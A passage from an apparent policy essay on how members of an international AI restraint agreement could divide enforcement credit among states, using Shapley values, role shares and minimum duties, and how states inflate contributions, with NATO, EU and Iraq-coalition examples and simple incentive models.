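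Even with a complete table, calculating Shapley values can be slow. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) proves that, for one model of shared security costs, no efficient algorithm can calculate them exactly unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) notes that sampling can give approximate answers for some kinds of problem. But only a handful of states will usually have helped to stop any one violation, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

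The harder problem is filling in the table. An engineer can estimate the price of a pipeline that nobody built because pipes and pumps have known costs, but nobody can replay a smuggling case without Singapore's police to see whether the chips would have got through. Yet changing a single entry can shift the shares a great deal. If H persuades members that I and X could not have stopped the violation without it, H's share triples from 20 to 60, while I's falls from 80 to 60 and X's falls from 20 to zero.

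States would therefore bargain over the table, and a cleverer formula probably wouldn't stop them. Young's book includes a proof by the economist Theodore Groves about a related problem, in which a firm's divisions share the cost of a common service. Groves shows that no rule can at once recover the full cost, get the divisions to report honestly what the service is worth to them, and use those reports to set the right level of service.

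States would also bargain over the list of participants. If I, H and X are all necessary, X gets 40 credits. But suppose X's export control covers a Dutch machine with essential German parts, and the Netherlands and Germany persuade the others to list them separately. Each of the four necessary participants then gets 30 credits, so the two exporters together get 60 for the same control. The state with the intelligence could respond by listing its satellites and its spies as two contributors. Young finds the same ambiguity in dividing the air fare of a mathematician on a lecture tour, which could be split among the sponsors or among the lectures.

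### Credit for being hard to replace

State I receives four times as much credit as H, regardless of what either spent, because I has no substitute. Suppose another state, J, develops equally good intelligence. Either I or J can then stop the violation with help from either H or X, so all four receive 30 credits. State I's credit has fallen from 80 to 30 although its work has not changed. The members are also safer because they no longer depend on one intelligence service. State I would therefore have a reason to discourage J, just as the Netherlands would have a reason to oppose a second manufacturer of lithography machines.

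Members may still have to reward an irreplaceable state for its position, even if its contribution costs it little, because it can do the most damage by staying out. But annual credit for position would keep rewarding the state for its geography or industrial history, and much of it would go to things the state would have done anyway. Members could instead recognise position once, when a state joins, perhaps with a seat on the Council in the MIRI draft, and reserve annual credit for work.

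Backups raise the opposite problem, since they may deserve credit for work they never have to do. If I and X stop the violation before H's inspectors start work, H seems to have contributed nothing. But H was ready to step in if X failed, and its Shapley value is 20 credits, provided that members fill in the table based on what each state was ready to do.

Grid operators face a similar problem with power stations that run only in emergencies. Several American operators credit a station by how much a little more of its capacity would reduce expected shortages, not by how often it runs. This is closer to measuring what the grid would lose without the station than to calculating a Shapley value, but it does give credit for readiness. Grid operators can draw on long records of demand and breakdowns, whereas members of a restraint agreement would have few violations to learn from and would have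 to rely on drills to find out whether H's inspectors could take over from X.

### Where people have used the method

The Shapley value has been much more popular with theorists than with the people who divide real bills. In *Applied Cost Allocation*, Bogetoft, Hougaard and Smilgins (2016) discuss the Aumann-Shapley method, which extends the Shapley value to goods that come in many small units. They write that economists have recommended the method almost unanimously for decades, but that it has had relatively few empirical applications. Users first have to estimate how costs vary with output, and the method does not specify who should pay when a firm spends more than it needed to. They propose ways around both problems and illustrate them with Danish waterworks.

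Telephone billing is one of the few practical cases. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, studied how an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk can recover the whole cost from many small users. According to Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), they used Aumann-Shapley prices to set the billing rates at Cornell University. Telephone billing is an easier case than enforcement because the exchange records every call.

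Airport runway costs are also easy to divide because the largest aircraft determines how much a runway costs, so analysts don't need to examine every group of users. All aircraft share the cost of the runway that the smallest needs, all but the smallest share the next increment, and so on. Young reports charges calculated this way for 13,572 landings at Birmingham airport in 1968–69. The charge per landing would have been about 33 times as high for a Boeing 707 as for a Fokker Friendship. Members could use this rule to share the cost of a chip-testing laboratory if the most demanding user determined how secure it had to be.

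The Swedish water study shows why participants might reject a split based on the Shapley value. A joint system for all six units would have cost 83.8 million crowns, compared with 108.6 million if each had supplied itself. But under the Shapley value, three of the units would have paid 27.69 million crowns in total, and those three could have built their own system for 27.26 million.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an American public agency that built dams in the 1930s, faced the same kind of problem. Its dams served navigation, flood control and power. Meeting these needs separately would have cost $554 million, compared with $413 million together. The TVA said it divided the joint cost by judgment, but according to a 1942 account cited by Young, it used a formula and rounded the answers.

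A refined version of that formula became the standard textbook method for reservoirs. It charges each purpose the extra cost of including it, then divides the rest in proportion to how much each purpose would still save compared with a separate project. In an example that Young adapted from the TVA's figures, with a total cost of $515 million, the bills for each purpose under this rule and the Shapley value differed by at most 2 percent. But the simpler rule has an odd defect, because raising the total cost by another $3 million would lower the bill for power by $169,000.

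Brazil's hydroelectric plants provide a closer analogy. The plants affect one another's output, and regulators divide credit for the joint output when they decide how much dependable energy each plant may claim. *Allocation of firm energy rights*, a project covering more than 170 plants, reports that Brazil was still using the "last addition" method, which credits a plant with what the system would lose without it. That method's results differed substantially from those of a method based on cooperative game theory. *Allocation of firm-energy rights among hydro agents using cooperative game theory* tested several methods on a system of about 100 plants and recommended Aumann-Shapley, while acknowledging that no single method was best.

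Researchers have modelled Shapley division for international cooperation more often than governments have applied it. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the gains within a simulated coalition of regions that cut emissions. None of the NATO measures described earlier divides credit this way. If regulators with engineering data and legal authority over the plants have kept to a cruder rule, rival governments are unlikely to agree on a full Shapley calculation for secret intelligence and sales that never took place.

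### Equal shares for necessary roles

Members could instead agree on a short list of roles and give each necessary role an equal share of the credit. If several states fill the same role, they divide its share. In the example where I needs only one partner, I gets 60 credits for finding the violation, and H and X split 60 credits for acting on it.

| Rule | I needs only one partner (I, H, X) | All three necessary (I, H, X) |
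|---|---|---|
| What members would lose without each state | 120, 0, 0 | 120, 120, 120 |
| Shapley value | 80, 20, 20 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Equal shares for necessary roles | 60, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Equal shares for all participants | 40, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 40 |

Sharing by role gives the same answer as the Shapley value when all three states are necessary, and gives the two substitutes more when only one of them is needed. Members need to agree only on what the task required, not on what every possible group could have done. The method also removes the advantage of splitting one contribution in two, because the Netherlands and Germany would share the 40 credits for export enforcement however many contributors were listed.

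The rule still has weaknesses. State I would lose half its credit if State J began to fill the same role. A state could also press for a new role that only it could fill, such as "regional coordination". Members should therefore settle the list of roles before anyone knows who will benefit. Within a role, they could divide the share by each state's requested work at a fixed tariff, so that effort also counts.

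Equal shares for all participants would be simpler still, but would reward states just for attending. If 120 credits were divided this way, a fourth state that contributed nothing could get 30 of them by sending one official to a meeting.

### Duties that no credit can replace

No division of credit works well for weakest-link tasks, where the weakest contribution determines the result, if states can substitute one contribution for another. Suppose a state must earn 100 credits a year (the numbers are invented) and earns 130 by lending inspectors. It then approves the export of a lithography machine to a non-member, and the members deduct 30 credits. The state has still met its obligation in full, but the non-member can now start making chips that inspectors won't count.

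Members could prevent this by setting minimum duties that no state can trade for other contributions. Every member would have to register its large clusters, admit inspectors, refuse prohibited exports and maintain a basic standard of customs enforcement. A state would earn credit only for work beyond these duties, and if it failed one, it would be in breach however many inspectors it lent.

This arrangement requires less information than a Shapley value, because members only have to judge whether each state meets the standard. It also fits the weakest-link rule, under which effort far above the minimum achieves little while another state is below it. But the standard gives states no reason to improve once they meet it, so members would have to raise it as smugglers adapted.

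Members would also have to choose a standard that poorer states could reach. If a port had to stop 60 percent of the disguised test shipments sent through it, some governments might fail for lack of scanners and trained staff, and expelling them would leave their ports outside the agreement. If the standard were lowered to 10 percent so that everyone could pass, smugglers would have little to fear. Members could set the higher standard, give poorer states a fixed period to reach it, and credit whichever states paid for the scanners and training. That credit should depend on the port passing the test, since a donor credited for equipment alone would have little reason to make sure it was used.

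## How contributions get inflated and what limits it

Any scheme that credits states for enforcement work also gives them a reason to inflate their contributions, that is, to report them as larger or more useful than they are. A state can do this without reporting any false figures. The table gives an invented AI example of each main form of inflation.

| Form | Example | Why the claim misleads |
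|---|---|---|
| Relabelling existing activity | A state renames 50 ordinary customs officers its "chip interdiction unit" | The officers were already doing the work |
| Overvaluing real goods | A state claims $16,000 for a used monitoring device that would sell for $7,000 | The device is real but worth less than the claim |
| Token participation | A state sends one official to join a 60-person inspection team | The state appears on the list of contributors but adds almost nothing |
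| Shifting effort to what members count | Customs officers open more containers and drop their investigations | The count is accurate, but other work suffers |

The evidence about these practices comes from an analogy with military alliances and coalitions, whose members also wanted credit for help that had no obvious price.

### Relabelling under NATO's two targets

NATO's 2025 pledge suggests why a definition matters, because it defines what counts toward its 3.5 percent target for core defence but not toward its 1.5 percent target for wider security. The Atlantic Council's *NATO’s spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* (2025) points out that the 1.5 percent target also came without an oversight mechanism or reporting standards. It warns that governments will be tempted to relabel existing civilian programmes. The Heritage Foundation's *NATO’s 1.5 Percent Infrastructure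 Target* (2026) also urges NATO to guard against creative accounting.

NATO expected 17 allies to meet the looser 1.5 percent target in 2026 and five to meet the stricter 3.5 percent target. Relabelling could explain part of that gap, but so could differences between the targets. The 1.5 percent target is lower and covers things that governments were already paying for, such as protecting power grids and computer networks. A government could reach it honestly by adding up those budgets for the first time. The 3.5 percent target requires most allies to find new money. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) counts twelve allies that only just exceeded 2 percent in 2025.

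Outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes, because NATO's official spending figures leave out the looser tier. To find out, they would need a list of each ally's projects and the date each one first entered a budget. Even if every ally reported honestly, much of this spending would not be additional, because the governments had planned it before they made the pledge.

The strict definition has at least allowed NATO to catch errors. In March 2026 NATO announced that every ally had met the older 2 percent guideline in 2025. Nieuws.nl's *Minstens drie NAVO-landen staken toch te weinig in defensie* (2026) reports that a check of the books then showed three had fallen short, partly because they had counted ineligible spending. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte confirmed in June that they were Czechia, Slovenia and Albania, according to Radio Prague International's *NATO chief*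 (2026). NATO officials asked the three countries to review and resubmit their figures. ICDS puts the revised figures at 1.86, 1.57 and 1.48 percent of GDP, so the CSIS count of 31 allies above the guideline was three too high.

Inflated claims may not explain the whole shortfall. ICDS notes that the revised figures record actual spending, while the earlier ones relied on plans. A government that expected to pay for equipment in December and paid in January would have missed the target without trying to mislead anyone. The published figures don't separate late payments from ineligible claims.

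Italy shows how a government can raise its reported effort within the rules. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni told parliament that Italy's defence and security spending would rise by 0.71 percentage points to 2.8 percent of GDP in 2026, mainly because of internal security (quoted in Perrone, *NATO spending*). Gulf Times' *Nato defence push already strains Europe’s budgets* (2026) gives police duties as an example of such spending. A year earlier, Italy had reached 2 percent mainly by adding military pensions to its reported total, according to Brookings' *Europe’s difficult trade-off between military and welfare spending*.

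NATO's definition includes pensions, so Italy was entitled to count them, and its earlier figures may have been too low. The Institute for Security and Development Policy notes that European states often pay for military retirement and healthcare outside their defence ministries' budgets. But counting pensions doesn't give the other allies any more protection. When Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, announced the result, he said the aim was to have the capabilities NATO asks for, not to reach a number.

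### The bridge to Sicily

Italian officials reportedly considered counting a proposed €13.5 billion bridge over the Strait of Messina toward the looser target, according to *Italy disavows plan to count massive Sicily bridge as NATO spending* (Kington, 2025). They would have classified it as "dual use", meaning useful to both civilians and the armed forces, because it would make bases in Sicily easier to reach. The investment bank Equita estimated that construction would cost about 0.2 percent of GDP a year at its peak, or about 13 percent of the looser target. Equita called counting the bridge "opportunistic accounting".

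The American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, objected publicly to counting bridges with no strategic military value. Italy then promised not to use the bridge to reach its NATO targets. Its transport ministry left the option open, however, by saying only that using NATO resources was "not currently on the agenda".

The military argument for the bridge had some merit, since an army needs bridges that can carry its tanks. The claim was weaker on additionality. Former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi had promoted the bridge as a landmark long before NATO adopted the 1.5 percent target, so Italy could hardly present the whole project as a response to it.

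The Atlantic Council proposes a rule that would settle many such cases. Under it, a government could count the cost of strengthening civilian infrastructure to carry heavy armour, but not the cost of the infrastructure itself. If strengthening the Messina bridge for tanks added €300 million to its price (an invented figure), Italy could claim €300 million instead of €13.5 billion. Members of a restraint agreement could apply the same rule to a new container port, crediting the scanners that inspect chip shipments but not the cranes and quays.

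It is harder to verify that staff are new than that scanners are. To find out whether a "chip interdiction unit" is new, members would need to know how many customs officers the state employed before the agreement and what they did. A government that expected this check could leave posts vacant until after it joined, then claim credit for filling them. Using average staffing over several earlier years as the baseline would reduce the credit it could gain this way.

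### Estonia's claims for arms sent to Ukraine

Parties can also dispute the value of a contribution that everyone agrees was real. The European Peace Facility is an EU fund that partly reimburses member states for weapons they give to Ukraine. In March 2023 Politico reported that Estonia had claimed the price of new equipment instead of the value of what it sent. DW's *Estonia* (2023) adds that this did not break the fund's rules.

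Five other countries faced the same accusation. According to Politico figures reproduced in LRT's *Lithuania, Estonia deny profiting from EU’s Ukraine aid reimbursements* (2023), Finland claimed 100 percent of the new purchase price, Latvia 99 percent, Lithuania 93 percent, Estonia 91 percent, France 71 percent and Sweden 26 percent. Lithuania's defence minister said that the information was inaccurate and that Lithuania had strictly followed the agreed method.

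Estonia's defence ministry called the article a malicious attempt to undermine allied unity. According to Postimees' *Estonian defmin*, the ministry said it had used replacement value only when a weapon was out of production or Estonia needed it to restore an essential capability. It had claimed book value or nothing for other items. An EU clearing house validated each donation, and all the weapons worked. The ministry also pointed out that Estonia began sending arms before the EU had set up the reimbursement scheme, so its first shipments can't have been a way of exploiting it.

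This is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but it doesn't fully answer the other governments' worry about sharing a limited fund. Luigi Scazzieri of the Centre for European Reform told DW that the money would run out very quickly if everyone claimed for new equipment. The exception for essential capabilities was also broad, because a small country bordering Russia could reasonably describe most of its weapons as essential.

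Suppose a fund has €100 million and pays the same percentage of every claim. Two states each send equipment with a book value of €100 million, so each gets €50 million. If the first state instead claims a replacement cost of €300 million, total claims rise to €400 million and the fund pays 25 percent of each. The first state now gets €75 million and the second gets €25 million, although neither has sent more equipment. The second state would soon switch to replacement cost as well.

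Claiming the replacement cost of donated equipment doesn't necessarily produce a profit. Lithuania's minister said his country would get back around 20 percent of the value of its aid. At that rate, a donor would receive €20,000 for a weapon that costs €100,000 to replace, and would have to find the other €80,000 itself. Whether the donor gained would depend on what the old weapon was worth and whether the donor needed a new one.

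The Pentagon had the opposite incentive when it valued arms for Ukraine, so a valuation method that seems cautious in one scheme can be generous in another. Members of a restraint agreement would need to choose their method before they knew who would be making claims, and state it clearly enough that donors who followed it would not later be accused of profiteering.

### Token participation

A correct list of members can still mislead. Shortly after the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003, the White House's *Coalition Members* (2003) named 48 countries, including the United States, as publicly committed to the coalition. Their contributions ranged from troops to "political support". Milbank (2003) found in *Many Willing, But Few Are Able* that six of the countries had no armed forces and that a government could join simply by letting the White House use its name.

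One of the six was Palau, whose president had written a letter of support while visiting Washington. Palau also offered its harbours and airports, but the United States declined because the islands are far from Iraq. The same access is valuable to American planners in the Pacific, so members can't judge an offer without knowing which task it is for.

Two countries supplied most of the fighting force. Milbank reported about 250,000 American troops, 45,000 British and 2,000 Australian, with small contingents from a few other countries. Daalder (2003) notes in *The Coalition That Isn't* that the official list grew from 30 to 46 countries in five days, and that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called the coalition larger than the one that fought Iraq in 1991. By Daalder's count, 32 countries joined the United States in combat in 1991 and sent 160,000 troops.

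In this case the coalition's leader had the strongest motive to inflate contributions, because it wanted the war to appear widely supported, and it also decided which countries were listed. According to Milbank, the White House removed Angola from the list without explanation, yet Angola was on the version dated 25 March. Germany, which opposed the war, was not listed, although it was doing more than many listed countries by helping to defend Turkey against Iraqi missiles.

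Token contributions are also common in UN peacekeeping. Coleman and Li (2022), in *Token Forces*, attribute this partly to the norm that states should use force multilaterally, which gives organisers a reason to welcome even tiny contingents. In UBC Political Science's *Q&A with Prof. Katharina Coleman & Prof. Xiaojun Li on new book*, they say around 60 percent of contributions are token, after a rise mostly between 1999 and 2005. Such contingents rarely add much capability, and they give UN officials more governments to manage. The mission may also be short of people if states that could send large units send a handful of people instead.

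However, Coleman and Li also find that token forces can help a mission by building political support for it. The same could be true of AI inspections. A finding that a state had carried out a covert training run would probably be more credible from a team drawn from twelve countries than from Americans alone, even if most of the twelve had sent only one person. A tariff that set a rate per inspector working day would give each of those countries a small credit for its small contribution. Inflation becomes a problem mainly when every participant gets the same recognition, or when the organiser uses the number of participating countries as evidence of strength.

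### Shifting effort to what members count

Contributors can also shift effort towards whatever earns credit, even if they report their work accurately. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with a model of an agent, such as an employee, who performs several tasks for a principal, such as an employer. The principal can measure some tasks better than others. In the main version of the model, the burden on the agent depends only on total effort, so rewarding one task draws attention away from the rest.

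They illustrate this with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, factory workers paid for each item they make may produce more items of lower quality, or stop looking after the machines.

Let t₁ be effort on a task that the principal can measure, t₂ effort on one it can't, and C(t₁ + t₂) the agent's cost of effort. The principal pays α for each unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂. If the agent moves one unit of effort from the second task to the first, total effort and cost stay the same, but pay rises by α. An agent who cares only about pay and cost will therefore put all their effort into the first task, however valuable the second is.

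If the principal pays a fixed wage instead, the agent gains nothing by neglecting the second task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the principal can measure one task well, as long as the agent will do some work without extra pay. More generally, the case for rewarding a task weakens as the other tasks competing for the agent's time become harder to measure.

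Suppose a customs service has 1,000 officer-days a year. Opening a container takes half a day and earns the state one credit, while investigating a smuggling ring takes 200 days and earns nothing because the result is uncertain. The state gets 2,000 credits if officers only open containers, but 1,600 if they also carry out one investigation, even though the investigation might lead to thousands of chips. An audit would not help, because the officers would have opened all 2,000 containers.

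Members could award two credits for each day of investigation, which would make investigating as rewarding as opening containers. But then the state could collect credits for investigators who did very little. Members could instead reduce the credit for opening containers. Officers would then have less reason to abandon other work, but they would search fewer containers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The technical body could credit one customs team for each container and another at a flat annual rate for investigations, but the government might still move its best officers to the team that earned more credit. Constraints can also substitute for rewards, which supports the minimum duties described earlier. If a state needed a working investigation unit to receive any credit, it could not give up its investigators to earn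 more credit elsewhere.

The model describes employees and probably exaggerates how readily states would respond to incentives. A customs service follows its own laws and has its own reasons to pursue smugglers, and the ministry that wants credit may not control it. The risk is greatest for work done only for the agreement, such as searching for chips that would pass through the country without harming anyone there.

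### A model of real effort and inflation

The multitask model explains misdirected effort. Another simple model shows how much of a report will be false when members can't tell real contributions from inflated ones. A state chooses real effort e and inflation f, and reports e + f. It earns p credits for each unit it reports. Real effort costs it e²/2 and inflation costs it kf²/2, where k measures how difficult or risky it is to inflate. The state chooses e and f to maximise

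p(e + f) − e²/2 − kf²/2.

It adds real effort until another unit would cost as much as it earns. The extra cost of real effort is e, so e = p. The extra cost of inflation is kf, so f = p/k. The inflated share of the report is therefore

f/(e + f) = (p/k)/(p + p/k) = 1/(1 + k).

If inflating a contribution costs as much as doing the work (k = 1), half the reported contribution is false. If k = 4, a fifth is false. The table shows what happens when members change the reward or make inflation more costly.

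| Reward p | Difficulty of inflating k | Real effort | Inflation | Inflated share | Credits paid per real unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 20% | 12.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 20% | 25 |

Doubling the reward doubles both real and false contributions, so the share of each stays the same. Raising k, for example through audits, reduces false contributions without reducing real ones. A scheme that offers generous credit before it has good auditors will therefore get more real work, but it will also credit a great deal of work that was never done.

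These results depend on the strong assumptions that the state cares only about credit and its own costs, that members pay for everything it reports, and that doing real work makes inflation neither easier nor harder. They also assume that the costs of real work and of inflation both rise with the square of the amount. In practice, a state might not inflate at all until the reward justified the risk of a scandal, and then inflate a lot.

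The result about rewards changes if a state benefits from its own work. Larger rewards then make its reports less accurate. Suppose each real unit is worth b to the state even without credit. The state then does e = p + b units of real work, while inflation remains p/k. With b = 10 and k = 4, the inflated share is about 11 percent at a reward of 10 and about 14 percent at a reward of 20. Without any credit, the state would still do 10 units of real work and have no reason to inflate.

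States will also have different values of k. Inflation will be riskier for a country with a free press, an independent audit office and a strong parliament than for one whose government controls all three. If k is 9 in the open country and 1 in the closed one, and the reward is 10, both do 10 units of real work. The open country reports about 11 units and the closed one reports 20, so the closed country earns 80 percent more credit for the same help. Discounting every report by the same percentage would not change that advantage.

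*Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker, 1989) studies a more general version of this problem, in which one of the two parties to a contract can falsify a report at a cost. For many kinds of cost, the best contract that avoids falsification makes payments rise more slowly than the reported amount, or not at all over part of the range. The best contract overall may tolerate some falsification, because preventing all of it can mean giving up too many of the contract's benefits. The paper is about sharing financial risk, so it supports modest rewards for enforcement only by analogy.

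### What the remedies cost

A closed definition lists what counts and excludes everything else. NATO's allowed it to correct three countries' figures, which would have been much harder under the looser target. But governments can sometimes change an activity to fit the list. Brookings reports suggestions that Italy might relabel coastguard patrols as military operations or make its tax police a military unit, though NATO would have the final say. A closed list also gives states no reason to try useful work that members didn't think of when they wrote the list. Members could reserve a small share of total credit, perhaps 5 percent, for unlisted work they approve in advance.

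Fixed tariffs prevent disputes like the one over Estonia, because donors can't choose how to value what they give. But they do nothing about relabelling, and could make effort-shifting worse by guaranteeing a reward for each listed service.

Audits deal more directly with false claims by raising k, but their benefits diminish. With a reward of 10, raising k from 1 to 4 saves the members 75 credits for each state. Raising it from 4 to 9 saves only about 14 more and probably requires more intrusive checks. The second increase may not be worth the auditors' time and the secrets it would expose.

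Random audits are cheaper if members are willing to punish what they find. If auditors examine one claim in ten and always detect false units, members can remove the expected gain from inflating claims by deducting ten times the false credit. Few governments would accept such a penalty for what might be a bookkeeping error. Auditing half the claims would reduce the necessary deduction to twice the false credit but require five times as many audits. Members could also treat credit as provisional until they had seen actual spending or completed work, which would have prevented NATO's premature announcement in March 2026.

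Members could instead review one another's claims, as NATO allies do with their capability targets. Officials who prepare such claims for their own governments know where to look for exaggeration. But friendly governments may go easy on one another in the hope of similar treatment, and rivals may be too harsh. The diplomats and EU officials who complained to Politico about Estonia were doing a sort of peer review, but they embarrassed a generous donor without settling whether the rules were sensible. A formal review should at least let the state under review reply before anyone publishes the result. Members could choose the reviewers by lot to make favours harder to exchange.

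A cap on in-kind credit, like the test-ban treaty's limit of half a state's assessed contribution, limits how much members can lose to inflation. In the model, it doesn't lower the false share of what states report. A state that can claim only a fixed total will reach it with the mixture of real effort and inflation that burdens it least, and 1/(1 + k) of that mixture is still false. With p = 10 and k = 1, a cap of 10 units reduces both inflation and real effort from 10 units to 5. Members give up useful inspections and equipment to limit false claims, so a cap makes most sense where audits are weak.

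A minimum cash payment doesn't have to be valued, and it keeps the technical body's staff paid when members offer equipment the body doesn't want. For a state that owes $10 million, a $5 million cash minimum is the same as a 50 percent cap on in-kind deductions. The two rules differ for states that owe nothing, which would include most parties to the MIRI draft. A cash minimum would require them to pay, and it could exclude a poor port state whose customs work was worth far more than its payment. Members could set the minimum in proportion to national income and exempt the poorest states.

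### Who should keep the count

All these remedies require someone to decide whether a claim is valid. In NATO, the secretariat collects the figures, but the United States has great influence over what follows from them. A member that powerful can make other governments take a target seriously. Whitaker's objection to the Messina bridge produced a retreat within days, probably faster than any formal review would have. In September 2026 the American envoy to NATO also called Czech spending "disappointing", as ABC News' *US envoy to NATO criticizes Czech Republic's 'disappointing' spending on defense* (2026) reported.

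It can also attach rewards and penalties that have little to do with the target. CSIS reports that in June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said that the United States' "annual NATO dues" would depend on other countries meeting their spending targets. If Hegseth meant the American share of NATO's common funds, about 14.9 percent of €4.6 billion in 2025, roughly €685 million was at stake. Withholding it would also hurt allies that had met their targets.

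Perrone reports that Whitaker named Poland, Germany and the Nordic and Baltic countries as examples to follow, and also announced separate talks with allies on access to bases and airspace. An ally might reasonably suspect that its reputation for spending depends partly on how it responds to requests about bases. The Iraq coalition shows the opposite danger, that a leader who wants to appear well supported will count contributions that barely exist.

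Members of a restraint agreement could reduce both dangers by dividing the work. The technical body would record what each state delivered, and outside auditors would test those records. The members would set the tariffs beforehand, and a published formula would turn credit into rewards such as computing time. A state could use the same records to appeal a decision. This arrangement would be less flexible, because a formula can't anticipate every useful contribution. Secret intelligence would still need separate treatment.

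The strongest members might refuse to give up their discretion. They could also keep it informally, since no formula would stop the United States from rewarding a friendly government through trade or arms sales. But a published count would make it harder to present such a reward as recognition for enforcement.

Under the MIRI draft, the agreement would have two strongest members, the United States and China, instead of one. Officials from each country would have good reason to challenge the other's doubtful claims, but less reason to object if both inflated their claims equally. If each country owed the technical body $50 million and deducted $20 million for overvalued equipment, they would still pay equal amounts of cash, but the body would receive $60 million instead of $100 million. The other members would depend on the inspections that the missing $40 million should have paid for, so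 they should choose the auditors who examine American and Chinese claims.
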